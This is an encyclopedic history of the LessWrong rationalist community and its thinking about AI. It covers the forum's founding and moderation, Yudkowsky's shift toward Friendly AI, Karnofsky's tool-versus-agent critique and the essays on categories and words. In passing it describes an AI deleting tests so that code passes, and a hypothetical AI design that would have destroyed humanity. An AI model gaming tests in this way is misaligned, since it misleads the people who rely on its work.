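# The LessWrong Rationalist Community and AI, from Yudkowsky's Sequences to Zvi Mowshowitz's Weekly Record

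## What LessWrong is and how it developed

LessWrong is a public internet forum about reasoning, decision-making and artificial intelligence (AI). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist and writer, founded it in 2009, and Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, now runs it. The rationalist community consists of the people who read the forum, follow a handful of related blogs and meet at local groups and conferences. According to the LessWrong FAQ, which the site's team first published in 2019, members aim to hold true beliefs and get better at achieving their goals. These official aims do not mention AI, but many of the arguments now heard about its dangers took shape on the forum.

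Five other writers matter to this history. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, started the blog from which LessWrong grew and argued with Yudkowsky about how fast AI would improve. Scott Alexander is the pen name of an American psychiatrist whose blogs became another gathering place for the community. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, became known for a more gradual and hopeful view of AI than Yudkowsky's. Gwern Branwen is the pseudonym of an independent essayist. The payments entrepreneur Patrick Collison guessed in an interview that Gwern might have forecast AI best from about 2019 on, a remark Lightcone Infrastructure quoted in a December 2025 fundraising appeal. Zvi Mowshowitz is a blogger who publishes a long weekly digest of AI news.

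### From a mailing list to a forum

Yudkowsky finished a first essay on machines smarter than people in November 1996, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*. The first email on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI and threats to human survival, went out on February 6, 2000. LessWrong Wiki's *History of Less Wrong* dates the list to "around 2001", but the earlier date is more reliable because it comes from the list's own archive. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the research nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was founded in July 2000. The discussions on SL4 disappointed Yudkowsky, and he decided that people needed to learn to reason before they could be useful on AI.

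In November 2006 Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a group blog about the systematic mistakes people make and how to correct them. Yudkowsky posted linked essays there almost daily, which became known as the Sequences. Two years later the blog had over a quarter of a million page views a month, but Yudkowsky, its most productive author, was behind schedule on everything else. Yudkowsky's *Whither OB?* (2008) gave readers three options: find about seven people who could each write one good post a week, open the blog to the community and sort posts by votes, or close it and leave the archive up. Yudkowsky leaned toward keeping the blog and adding a community site beside it, writing, "It feels premature, but I would like to try."

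Many readers thought the community site was a bad idea. They had seen Digg and Reddit, where users voted links up and down, and expected groupthink and falling standards. Yudkowsky went ahead, using Reddit's open-source code. A test version of LessWrong opened on February 26, 2009, and ordinary members could post from March 5. The original plan was to promote the best posts to Overcoming Bias, but the two sites soon separated, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog.

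From February 2010 to March 2015 Yudkowsky serialized *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long piece of fan fiction in which Harry, raised by an Oxford scientist, arrives at the school of magic and starts running experiments. In a 2013 survey of 1,636 LessWrong readers, a quarter said they had discovered the site through the story. Four of MIRI's larger donors of 2013 also told the institute that they had first come across it through the story, according to Timelines Wiki.

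Members in those years seem to have talked mostly about subjects other than AI. In Slate Star Codex's *Five Years and One Week of Less Wrong* (2014), Alexander listed what the forum had worked out since its founding. The list has entries on why people fail to do what they have decided to do, the theory of rational choice, unreliable medical studies, effective charity and polyamory, but AI has no entry of its own. Alexander was writing from memory and by personal taste, and MIRI's research certainly had readers on the site, but he was one of the forum's most popular authors, so his list is some evidence of what members discussed.

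### Dispersal and relaunch

By then many of the best writers had left. Alexander, who had posted on LessWrong under the name Yvain, opened the blog Slate Star Codex in February 2013, and much of the community's attention moved there. (Its successor, Astral Codex Ten, dates from 2021.) LessWrong Wiki gives several reasons why others left around 2013. The community in the San Francisco Bay Area had grown, so people could talk in person. A new nonprofit, the Center for Applied Rationality, was teaching reasoning techniques mostly offline. Writers with their own blogs also no longer had to worry about whether a subject suited the forum. According to the wiki, AI research drew Yudkowsky away, while the EA Forum's history of the site says he turned mainly to fan fiction, though both accounts can be true.

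The voting system also did some damage. In July 2014 a moderator banned a member for downvoting certain people's comments in bulk. The same person apparently came back under another name, and in December 2016 the site disabled downvoting for a while. Activity had peaked in 2011–13 and hit bottom in 2016–17, according to the AI Alignment Forum's *History of Less Wrong*, and some members declared the site dead.

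A team under Oliver Habryka took over in 2017, rewrote the software and opened the new version to the public on September 20. According to LessWrong's own short history, the forum had relied on volunteers until then and now had its first full-time developers. Activity recovered. In 2021 the team took the name Lightcone Infrastructure and expanded its work, which now includes Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley, and the website for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of the near future that Alexander helped write.

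The more important step for the history of AI came in 2018, when the same team built the AI Alignment Forum, a companion site for technical research on making AI systems do what people intend. According to the EA Forum's entry on it, the site went into testing in July and opened officially on October 29, replacing a smaller forum from around 2015. The team wanted one place where established researchers could talk to each other and newcomers could catch up. Habryka later wrote for Lightcone Infrastructure that, until then, learning the field mostly meant talking to a few people around MIRI and Christiano. He estimated that learning it from public materials alone took more than 200 hours in 2017, if it was possible at all, but only 20 to 30 hours by 2020. Rohin Shah of the AI company DeepMind was more restrained, saying that the forum had raised the quality of teaching materials from 0.1 to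 3 out of 10. Neither was disinterested, since Habryka was asking for donations and Shah had compiled one of the essay series with which the forum opened. The site's use is easier to establish, as AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021) reported about two thousand posts from several hundred researchers near its third birthday.

LessWrong depends on donations. Habryka warned in December 2025 that Lightcone Infrastructure would probably shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million for the coming year. By June 2026, the donation page for *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155, which may not include gifts made in other ways. The forum is still running.

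### How a post travels

A newcomer's first post goes to a moderator, who may reject it. Lightcone Infrastructure reported that the amount of new material for moderators to review more than tripled during 2025, and that much of it was AI-generated text that broke the site's rules.

If the post gets through, moderators decide whether it belongs on the front page. Front-page posts should be relevant to the forum's main interests, not depend on recent events, and be written to explain more than to persuade. Everything else is a personal blog post, which can be about anything but stays out of the main list unless a reader changes their settings.

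Each post and comment then gets a score, called karma, that rises with upvotes and falls with downvotes. Votes from members who have earned more karma count for more, and anyone can hold the button down to cast a strong vote. The main list weighs karma against age, so popular posts stay near the top for longer. An upvote is supposed to mean "I want to see more of this" rather than "this is true", and since 2022 members have been able to vote separately on whether they agree with a comment. High karma is therefore decent evidence of what established members value, but much weaker evidence of what they believe.

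The moderators choose about three front-page posts a week to highlight, which they call curation. According to the LessWrong FAQ, curated posts were emailed to more than 30,000 subscribers as of January 2025. Moderators almost never curate news, so even a very popular weekly digest is unlikely to be chosen.

In the annual review, members go back over the posts of a past year, review them and vote again, this time knowing how the ideas have held up. The first review covered 2018, when members published more than 2,000 posts. It used quadratic voting, in which each further vote for the same post uses up more of a member's points than the last, so backing one favorite heavily leaves few points for the others. The team printed a selection of the winners as a set of books.

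LessWrong and the Alignment Forum share accounts and software. Every Alignment Forum post automatically appears on LessWrong, marked with an omega symbol, but a LessWrong post appears on the Alignment Forum only if one of that forum's members or moderators promotes it. Non-members take part through LessWrong. MIRI's *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018) presented this arrangement as a way to let newcomers prove themselves while leaving specialists room to talk. Cross-posted work has two scores, one from the specialists and one from everyone.

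### Six terms

A language model is an AI system trained to predict text. Given the words "the capital of France is", it assigns a high probability to "Paris". Further training turns this kind of system into a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. A single system that could keep a firm's accounts, draft its contracts and design its next product might qualify, but a chess program does not. People draw the line in different places, and some disagreements about AGI are really about its definition. Superintelligence means AI that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task as decisively as chess programs already beat grandmasters.

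Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its makers, or humanity, intend. If a programmer asks an AI to fix some code so that it passes its tests, and the AI deletes the tests, that is a small failure of alignment. Much of the writing on LessWrong concerns what the same sort of failure would mean in a superintelligence. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. People call a one-week takeoff fast and a ten-year takeoff slow. Timelines are estimates of when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive, such as "an even chance by 2035". Timelines and takeoff speed are separate questions, since a person can expect AGI to arrive late and the takeoff to be fast, or the reverse.

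### Rationalists, effective altruists and safety researchers

Outsiders often treat rationalists, effective altruists and professional AI safety researchers as one group. Rationalists are interested in thinking well and have read much of the same material. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their money and time. Many of them work on malaria or farm animal welfare and have no particular interest in AI. Professional AI safety researchers study AI safety for a living at AI companies, universities, nonprofits and government institutes, and some have never read the Sequences.

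Even so, LessWrong and effective altruism overlap considerably. Alexander put the share of LessWrong members who considered themselves effective altruists at 30% in 2014, and a survey of 3,060 users in 2016 found about 22%. In a 2014 survey of effective altruists, 31% had first heard of the movement through LessWrong, but by 2020 that had dropped to about 8%, as the movement found other ways to recruit. LessWrong did not create effective altruism, however. According to Slate Star Codex, the founders of the movement's main early organizations were already committed to effective charity when they came to LessWrong, and the forum was not an especially important influence on any of them.

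The best figures on what influenced safety researchers come from a 2023 survey by Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. It asked about 350 people who it thought were doing promising work on global catastrophes, including those involving AI, what had most influenced their careers. About 45 put Yudkowsky's writing among their top four influences and about 40 put the rest of LessWrong there, according to figures published by Lightcone Infrastructure, so at most about a quarter of respondents named either. About 125 named 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist career advice charity. Eli Rose, a grantmaker on the team that ran the survey, cautioned that people who answer such a survey are mostly people who benefited, so the results provide little evidence about anyone the forum put off.

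### The evidence and its weak points

Members of this community published and dated their arguments, so there is an unusually full record of what they thought about AI, but it needs careful handling. There is little evidence about motives besides the founders' own testimony, and people are bad at remembering what it was like not to know something. Alexander noticed this when he reread the Sequences and found them obvious, though he still vividly remembered being shocked by them. Essays about concepts can show that two people mean different things by "intelligence", but not what sort of machine anyone will build. An argument from principle depends on its premises, and for years nobody had a system on which to test the premises about advanced AI.

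Dated forecasts are harder to fudge because events show whether they were right. But people requote the hits and forget the misses, and many predictions were too vague to score. Members' tests of released models examine real behavior, but often one person tried a few prompts on one model, and the next model may behave differently within months. Post counts and surveys measure attention only among people who chose to post or answer. Outsiders' studies aren't biased by loyalty to the community, but there are few of them, and outsiders tend to meet the loudest members first.

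## Why a worry about AI produced a site about reasoning

As a teenager, Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence to arrive as soon as possible, and it took him about six years to decide that his own plans for building it could have killed everyone. He blamed the delay on bad reasoning. Most of this story comes from autobiographical essays he posted in the autumn of 2008, but enough of his writing from 1996 to 2001 survives to check his memory on several points.

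### The hurry to build superintelligence

Yudkowsky read a book by Jerry Pournelle when he was nine that answered predictions of famine and exhausted resources with faith in technology, according to his *Raised in Technophilia* (2008). He grew up thinking it was fairly clear who the good guys and the bad guys were. In *Sites* (November 1996), he announced a web page that offered an "Interim Meaning of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He used "the Singularity" to mean the creation, through technology, of an intelligence greater than any human's.

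Three years later, in *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set a target date of 2010 for an AI that could improve itself past human ability, and preferred 2005. The dates were more a deadline than a forecast, because he expected nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of molecules) to lead to weapons that could wipe out humanity, and he wanted a superintelligence in place first to prevent that. Volunteers would write the core software in the open, an industry would grow up around it, and a nonprofit would pay for the last stage. If governments tried to regulate AI, supporters were to fight the rules or, failing that, evade them. He was already thinking about human extinction, but he expected the threat to come from nanotechnology rather than AI.

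Yudkowsky thought AI itself would be safe because he believed a mind much smarter than ours would work out what was right and do it. He also argued for going ahead with AI even if nothing was right. In *Singularity Analysis* (1998) he gave a "moderate probability" to a superintelligence finding every goal worthless and stopping. This didn't worry him, because he thought the possibility cancelled out of any decision about where to put one's effort.

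The cancelling works like this. Let p be the probability that life has meaning, and let U(a) be the value of some action a if it does. If life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero, so the expected value of a is

p × U(a) + (1 − p) × 0 = p × U(a).

The expected value of a second action, b, is p × U(b). The difference between the two expected values is p × (U(a) − U(b)), and its sign doesn't depend on p as long as p is above zero. A person can therefore act as if life has meaning without knowing whether it does. Philosophers had failed for 2,500 years to find that meaning, so people needed a superintelligence to find it for them. Anyone who objected that the superintelligence might kill us had to hold either that killing us was right or that nothing was right, and if nothing was right, building it wasn't wrong.

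The algebra is correct, but it rests on flawed premises. Yudkowsky's *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008) identifies the worst one, his unnoticed assumption that "right" means whatever would compel any possible mind to act. If no argument could compel every possible mind to act, a superintelligence could have any level of intelligence and still not care whether people live. He also saw that he had treated value as a substance, with zero meaning that none was present. The calculation only requires all outcomes to have equal value, so it gives the same result if each is worth 100.

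Dan Fabulich had told Yudkowsky much the same thing in March 1999, in a mailing-list post titled *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*. He objected that "objective meaning" and "no meaning at all" were not the only possibilities. A goal can matter only to the person who has it and still be a real goal. Yudkowsky later said that he had been very good at finding flaws in other people's positions but had not looked as hard for flaws in his own.

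### How the belief broke

Yudkowsky first had doubts about his position in 2000 when, as he told it in *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), he wondered whether some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. His own premises gave that preference no weight, but people who held it would have a reason to oppose his project and back a different one. Brian Atkins, who had put up the first money for the Singularity Institute, would presumably rather not die, and it seemed unfair to Yudkowsky to take his money for a machine that ignored that preference.

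So Yudkowsky began to design a fallback, a set of values that programmers could write into the AI in case it found none by itself. He thought this was a minor fix, but to design it he had to ask, for the first time, what would make a machine behave well. He could no longer answer that the machine would see what is right. He called the goal Friendly AI, meaning AI that benefits people and doesn't harm them.

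For the next year or two, Yudkowsky changed his opinions without changing his plans much. According to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), he admitted a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then a 20% chance, and each time he revised his case for rushing ahead. He still planned for the institute to start coding as soon as it had the money.

This ended because of a science fiction story that Yudkowsky never finished, according to *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008). The story involved a device that could not think and had not evolved, yet forced a chosen outcome to happen. He had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, and the device gave him a third case. He saw that all three were what he called optimization processes, each of which "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". That region need not be a good one. A machine with a model of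 the world and a way of ranking outcomes will steer toward whatever ranks highest. He looked back at the AI he had designed in 1997 and concluded that it would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run, and destroyed humanity in the process.

Yudkowsky dates his full realization of the mistake to late 2002. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) is more about the excuses he had made than about AI. He had argued that if he slowed down, someone more careless would build AI first, and that some risk of a basic mistake was worth tolerating. He now saw that a project could be the best available, follow all the rules of science and still kill everyone, because "Nature was allowed to kill me." Only saying that he wasn't ready and didn't yet know how to do it could have saved him. The essay ends with the words "that was when my training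 as a rationalist began."

### What the old documents confirm

Yudkowsky admitted that this testimony was weak. He was unsure what order the events came in, "let alone what year", and he couldn't bear to reread his old work. Someone who had been there had already corrected him once. A commenter on *My Naturalistic Awakening* dated most of the change about a year earlier than he did.

The early part of the story is well supported. Yudkowsky's posts and essays from the 1990s contain both the hurry and the cancelling argument. He revised his web pages, though, so their dates need some care. A commenter on LessWrong's *Timeline of Major Eliezer Yudkowsky Publications* noticed that the supposed 1996 essay on the Singularity mentions an institute founded in 2000, and could find no copy older than a revision from that year. The slogan can be dated reliably only because he also put it in a dated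 email.

Yudkowsky's account of 2001 fits the record less well. He remembered Friendly AI at that time as a contingency plan for an unlikely case. But in June 2001 he published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a technical work nearly the length of a book, and wrote in its opening chapters that the future of humanity was at stake and that failure could do arbitrarily large harm. He said designers should plan for an AI that went on to superintelligence in weeks or hours, leave no room for unrecoverable errors on the way, and assume that they themselves would make fundamental philosophical mistakes. The confidence he remembered does match the record. He doubted that it would be very hard to make an AI's good conduct survive programming errors, and he hoped designers would look back and say, "We won this cleanly, easily, and with plenty of safety margin."

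Yudkowsky's 2001 work also came close to his 2002 insight about squeezing the future into a narrow region. He explained there that a thermostat steers a room toward "a particular volume of phase space", meaning the set of physical arrangements that all count as 73 degrees. Perhaps he only later became willing to apply the idea to his own design.

A third mismatch concerns Yudkowsky's plan to develop AI in the open. In 2008 he listed abandoning this plan among the few practical effects of his new worry. But in a note he had added to *The Plan to Singularity* by April 2001, he wrote nothing about danger and gave another reason, that a small private team might need fewer resources than he had supposed.

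None of this makes the 2008 essays dishonest, and if anything Yudkowsky is too hard on himself in them. But the documents can only show what he wrote and when. His own account is the only evidence for which thought changed his mind and whether the unfinished story mattered as much as he remembered. When he gave that account, he was writing daily essays on how people change their minds, and he had every reason to see his own life as an example.

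### Why teach reasoning first

Most of the mistakes Yudkowsky found in his past were errors of reasoning that anyone could make about diets or politics, not errors about computers. He had asked whether he was *allowed* to believe ideas he liked and whether he was *forced* to believe ideas he disliked. He had also accepted a clever excuse in place of a definition. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he told readers of Overcoming Bias that his posts there were "the letter I wish I could have written to myself".

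He also gave a practical reason in a 2011 interview, saying that the people he had failed to win over to AI work lacked the basics they needed to follow the advanced arguments. Those basics included knowing about scope insensitivity, the tendency to care about as much for two thousand victims as for two hundred thousand, and the affect heuristic, the habit of judging a thing by how it makes you feel. He thought people with those habits would always choose a charity for sick kittens over preventing extinction. Someone who reasons badly about charities, which have some results to look at, is also unlikely to do better with a long argument about a machine nobody has built.

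Yudkowsky reported that the institute grew faster and attracted more interesting people once he began writing about the basics. This is some evidence that the essays brought people in, but it doesn't show whether those people judged arguments about AI better than others did.

The LessWrong wiki's *Topic that must not be named* records that Yudkowsky banned discussion of AGI and the Singularity on LessWrong until the end of April 2009, roughly the site's first two months. Members joked about the topics that must not be named, and sometimes extended the joke to the Singularity Institute. The wiki doesn't give a reason for the ban. Perhaps Yudkowsky wanted the site to become something other than a fan club for his views on AI before allowing the subject. But he set an end date from the start, so he evidently expected members to discuss AI there eventually.

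### Karnofsky's critique and the tool argument

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a thorough review of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong, explaining why he would not recommend donating to it. Part of his complaint was about the organization itself. He saw few impressive achievements or endorsements, and he thought its people believed themselves unusually rational without much to show for it. This charge was awkward because the institute's founder had spent years teaching rationality.

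The rest was about AI. Karnofsky agreed that a machine set to maximize some formula for human good would be extremely dangerous, but doubted that the institute's theoretical work would reduce the danger. He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of machine. An *agent*, in his terms, works out which action best serves its goal and carries it out, while a *tool* does the same calculation but only displays the result. Google Maps, for example, finds the best route to the airport but doesn't steer the car, and the driver can ignore the route. If very powerful AI could work this way, people could review its plans before acting on them, and could even use it to study how to build a safe agent.

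Yudkowsky replied that the map is a misleading example because everyone understands what makes a route good. If someone instead asks for a plan to cure cancer, the software has to search a vast number of possible plans and pick one, and that plan may have thousands of consequences that no person can check. The software must also choose which of these to mention, and choosing well requires knowing what people would mind, which is most of the Friendly AI problem. The builders of the first superintelligence also can't ask a superintelligence how to write its code. He added that it was odd to blame the institute for neglecting an idea that hardly anyone in AI had proposed.

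The reply is strong for plans too complicated to inspect, but weaker for the many jobs where a person can check the answer. Karnofsky's distinction does reduce the danger in those jobs. Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, answered the organizational complaints separately and conceded a good deal.

In 2013 the institute took the name MIRI and turned to technical research. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is a transcript of a 2013 meeting where Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky explained this change to Karnofsky and two scientists: Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, a biophysicist who later co-founded Anthropic. Muehlhauser said that for most of its history the institute had worked on strategy, community-building and rationality training, which other groups such as the Center for Applied Rationality had now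 taken over. He expected technical work to attract stronger thinkers and appeal more to academics, and he thought nobody else would do it. Yudkowsky said more bluntly that civilization was not handling the problem, so "just go do it". Neither gave Karnofsky's critique as the cause. It may have influenced them, but the main evidence for that is the timing.

They did not persuade their guests of everything. Steinhardt doubted that safety had to be designed in from the ground up, or that mathematicians were the right people to recruit. Amodei asked whether a vision system built from opaque statistical methods would really make a larger AI unsafe. Yudkowsky said he would be fairly comfortable with such a part if it only formed beliefs about the world. He was much more nervous about parts that chose actions, and above all about parts that could rewrite the system. He also doubted that testing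 could guarantee safety. If a thousand items drawn from a barrel are all sound, the next one probably is too, but a system's behavior after it becomes superintelligent is not a draw from the same barrel as its earlier tests.

### Recruitment, or reasoning for its own sake?

All this could mean that LessWrong was a recruiting ground for AI work. Yudkowsky came close to saying so in a 2011 interview. He said his long-term goal was the survival of intelligent life descended from humans, and that he still thought self-improving AI was the best means to it. He had been thinking about how to win supporters since at least 1999, when *The Plan to Singularity* proposed spreading the idea among programmers and rich people in Silicon Valley. Muehlhauser also counted rationality training among the institute's former activities.

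On the other reading, good reasoning was the point, and AI was one subject among many. Yudkowsky's interest in reasoning was certainly older than his fear of AI. In September 1998, he wrote in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* that a good philosophy contradicts your wishes instead of helping you rationalize them. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan's interview with him for Scientific American, he gave a motive unrelated to recruitment. He said that anyone who gets far enough in understanding machine intelligence will start having ideas about how people could think better too.

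Readers were already arguing about this in 2008. One commenter on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* brought up a December 2002 message in which Yudkowsky said he would like to see research on enhancing human intelligence if somebody would pay at least $100 million a year for it. The commenter concluded that the blog must be his enhancement project. Another commenter had suggested much the same six weeks earlier, and said that Yudkowsky had denied it.

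The recruiting reading better explains why Yudkowsky put so much work into the essays and the site when he did, but it needs one qualification. He had once been committed to a bad plan himself, so he needed people who could tell him when a plan was bad, not just more committed supporters. He could not train such people to reason only about AI, or ensure that they would agree with him. Karnofsky's critique of Yudkowsky's institute got a great many upvotes on Yudkowsky's own forum. Plenty of members also took the training and did nothing about AI, which would fit with Alexander leaving AI off his 2014 list of the forum's achievements.

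## Early writing on words and its use in arguments about AI

Yudkowsky thought people needed some basics of reasoning, including how words work, before they could argue usefully about AI. In early 2008 he wrote *A Human's Guide to Words*, a 28-essay part of the Sequences. Its subject, according to the LessWrong Wiki, is "why you often can't define a word any way you like". Few of the essays are about AI, but he and other members later applied their lessons to words such as "intelligence", "agent" and "AGI".

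### Blue eggs and red cubes

In *Disguised Queries* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a new factory worker who has to sort objects from a conveyor belt into two bins. Blue egg-shaped objects are "bleggs" and red cubes are "rubes". The worker soon notices that bleggs are also furry, slightly flexible and opaque, while rubes are smooth, hard and a little translucent. When a purple egg comes along that is furry and flexible like the bleggs, the supervisor says it still goes in the blegg bin.

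The factory sorts these objects for the metal inside. Bleggs contain vanadium and rubes contain palladium, so perhaps "blegg" really means "object containing vanadium". But only about 98% of ordinary bleggs contain vanadium, and the other 2% contain palladium. (Vanadium is in 95% of purple bleggs and 92% of hard ones.) If a worker scans an ordinary-looking blue egg and finds palladium, it goes in the rube bin, because the bins are for metals. But nearly all bleggs also glow faintly in the dark, and the ones with palladium glow as often as the others, so anyone who has to guess whether this egg will glow should treat it as a blegg.

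The question "is it a blegg?" has no single answer because it stands in for some other question, such as "which bin does it go in?" or "will it glow?" Yudkowsky called it a disguised query. He thought the same of arguments over whether atheism is a religion. The people arguing seem to want to know whether atheists reason better than believers or are less likely to turn violent, and they can't learn either from a dictionary.

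### Why the question still feels open

Suppose the worker has checked everything and found that the egg is blue and furry, glows, and contains palladium. No practical question remains, yet many people would still want to ask whether it is *really* a blegg. Yudkowsky explained this with a comparison from *Neural Categories* between two designs for a simple neural network, a set of connected units that pass signals to each other. Both designs predict an object's unseen properties from those observed.

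Network 1 has a unit for each of five properties (color, shape, texture, glow and metal) and a connection between every pair. A learning rule strengthens the connection between two properties that often occur together. If someone enters the properties of a furry, reddish-purple egg, signals pass between the units until the network settles on "glows" and "contains vanadium". Network 1 has no unit for "blegg". Network 2 has the same five units, but each connects only to a sixth unit in the middle, which represents the category. The observed properties push the middle unit toward "blegg" or "rube", and the middle unit then predicts the unobserved properties.

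For N properties, Network 1 needs N(N − 1)/2 connections and Network 2 needs only N. With five properties that is 10 against 5, and with a hundred it is 4,950 against 100. Network 1 can also take a long time to settle, and it can count the same evidence twice. If its estimate that the egg glows goes up, that raises its estimate that the egg contains vanadium, which then raises the first estimate again.

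Network 1's extra connections let it store more detail. Because it links color directly to glow, it can store the fact that red objects never glow, even furry ones that otherwise resemble bleggs. Network 2 can't store this because it lacks that link. Without extra units, neither network works well if sea-blue color and a round shape each suggest vanadium but together always mean palladium.

Yudkowsky guessed that the brain is more like Network 2, which would explain the odd feeling. Once someone has filled in all five properties, Network 1 has nothing left to compute, but the middle unit of Network 2 can still be on or off. A person with such a brain would experience the unsettled unit as an undiscovered fact about the egg. The same thing may happen when people agree about Pluto's orbit, shape and mass but still argue about whether it is a planet. Yudkowsky thought that even "it depends how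 you define 'planet'" was a Network 2 reply, because it is about how to wire the middle unit.

This account of the brain is a guess, and Yudkowsky said that neither network was biologically realistic. But the advice doesn't depend on it. One reader pointed out that people had phrases such as "in name only" for this mistake long before they knew anything about neurons. Pluto is also a less clear example than the egg, because astronomers could still ask whether Pluto had cleared other objects out of its neighborhood, and they needed a naming scheme for the large bodies they were finding near it.

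### Thingspace

Some categories are more useful than others. To explain why, Yudkowsky's *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* pictures every object as a point in "thingspace", which has a dimension for each property an object could have. A robin's coordinates include its mass (about 70 grams), volume, color, top speed and every letter of its DNA. Heavier robins tend to be bigger, so robins fall roughly along a line on a plot of mass against volume. When many dimensions are considered at once, robins form a tight cluster, sparrows and pigeons form others nearby, penguins and ostriches lie farther out, and the word "bird" names the whole group of clusters.

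On this view, a definition only has to point a listener to the right part of the space. "Feathered flying things" excludes penguins, but listeners can still tell that it refers to birds, so Yudkowsky considered objections to it nitpicking. A natural cluster may have no list of properties that all its members share and everything else lacks.

Yudkowsky went on to argue in *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* that there are far more possible categories than possible objects. Five yes-or-no properties allow 2⁵ = 32 kinds of object. A category can include or exclude each kind, so there are 2³² possible categories, more than four billion. Nearly all of them are useless, and anyone who picks out a good one has already learned a lot about the world.

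Readers pointed out that whether points in thingspace form a cluster depends on how much each dimension counts toward the distance between them. Nobody can say whether ten grams is a bigger difference than one shade of red. Statisticians often rescale the dimensions so that the data vary equally along all of them, but that is only a convention, and a different one can produce different clusters. In his bird example, Yudkowsky chose distances that match how similar things seem to people, so the clusters depend partly on human judgment. He also admitted that thingspace might be too poorly defined to have a size.

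A better test of a category may be whether knowing that something belongs to it makes the thing's other properties nearly independent of each other. Once you know that an animal is a cat, learning that it has whiskers tells you little about whether it purrs. Network 2 works well when this holds, as it often does for animals, partly because cats share cat DNA, which causes most of their other properties.

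### Tabooing a word

People who use one word for two different clusters of things can argue even when they agree about the facts. Yudkowsky's example in *Disputing Definitions* is the puzzle of whether a tree that falls in a forest makes a sound if nobody is there. Albert thinks it does, and Barry asks how it can be a sound if nobody hears it, though they don't disagree about what happened in the forest. Albert appeals to the conservation of energy, they insult each other, and finally they open a dictionary, where each finds a definition that supports him.

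Yudkowsky's remedy comes from Taboo, a party game in which a player has to get a partner to say a word such as "baseball" without using "bat", "pitch" or "base". To taboo a word is to restate a claim without that word or any close synonym. Without "sound", Albert has to say that the tree makes vibrations in the air, and Barry has to say that nobody has the experience of hearing them, and both are right. If they still want short words, they can call the vibrations an "alberzle" and the experience a "bargulum", so that neither has to give in.

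Tabooing can also uncover a real disagreement that a shared word was hiding. If Albert and Barry both call Socrates "human", but only Albert expects him to die after drinking hemlock, they disagree about what will happen and can find out who is right. One LessWrong reader got into the argument about sound with an acquaintance and discovered that she was a solipsist, who believed that nothing happened in the forest when nobody was there, not even vibrations.

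### When a word is worth having

If people can always swap a word for a description, it isn't obvious why they need words for complicated things. Yudkowsky's answer in *Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace* comes from information theory, the mathematics of efficient messages. In an ideal code, a message with probability p has a length of −log₂ p bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A message that comes up half the time takes 1 bit, and one that comes up an eighth of the time takes 3, so common messages are short. The average length is called the entropy, written H. For four messages with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, it is

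1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits.

Mutual information is the amount that one variable tells you about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y).

Here H(X,Y) is the entropy of X and Y taken together. I is the average number of bits saved by describing them together instead of separately, which is zero if they are unrelated and positive if they are related.

Suppose half the objects on the belt are blue and half are red, half contain vanadium and half palladium, and color and metal match 98% of the time. Color takes 1 bit to report and metal takes another, so reporting them separately costs 2 bits. But the four combinations have probabilities of 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.01, which gives

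H(X,Y) = −2 × 0.49 × log₂ 0.49 − 2 × 0.01 × log₂ 0.01 ≈ 1.01 + 0.13 = 1.14 bits.

The two properties therefore share 1 + 1 − 1.14 = 0.86 bits of information. A single word for "blue with vanadium" takes only −log₂ 0.49 ≈ 1.03 bits instead of 2. Describing a mismatched object then takes more, about 6.64 bits, but mismatches are so rare that the average description still gets shorter. Real bleggs have more than two linked properties, so the word shortens descriptions even more.

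Yudkowsky contrasted this with "wiggin", an invented word for a person with green eyes and black hair. If those features go together no more often than chance, and wiggins have nothing else in common, the word saves nothing. He called it a lie, because listeners will assume it names a group worth knowing about. In the same essay he gave a table of two weakly related variables and said he was confident they shared some information, though he hadn't checked. They share only about 0.04 bits, hardly enough to justify a new word.

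### Categories drawn to suit people

One reader objected that someone might simply like people with green eyes and black hair and want a word for them. Another replied that these people would then share one more property, being liked by the speaker. Scott Alexander and Zack Davis, another LessWrong member, argued about the same issue at much greater length.

Alexander argued on Slate Star Codex that people make categories for their own purposes and may draw the boundaries accordingly. He imagined King Solomon running one ministry for *dag*, a Hebrew word for fish that here covers whales too, and another for *behemah*, or land animals. Whale experts need boats, so it makes sense to put them with the fishermen, and it doesn't matter for the ministry's work that whales nurse their young. Alexander applied this to gender, arguing that people should classify transgender men and women by the gender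 they identify with, because doing so spares them suffering and requires no false belief about anyone's body.

Davis's main reply was *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019). He didn't deny that dolphins look like fish, but he argued that people use a word to infer what they haven't seen from what they have, so moving its boundary changes which inferences are correct. Davis was defending Yudkowsky's original position, since Yudkowsky had already written in *Disguised Queries* that the points in thingspace "don't move around when we redraw a boundary".

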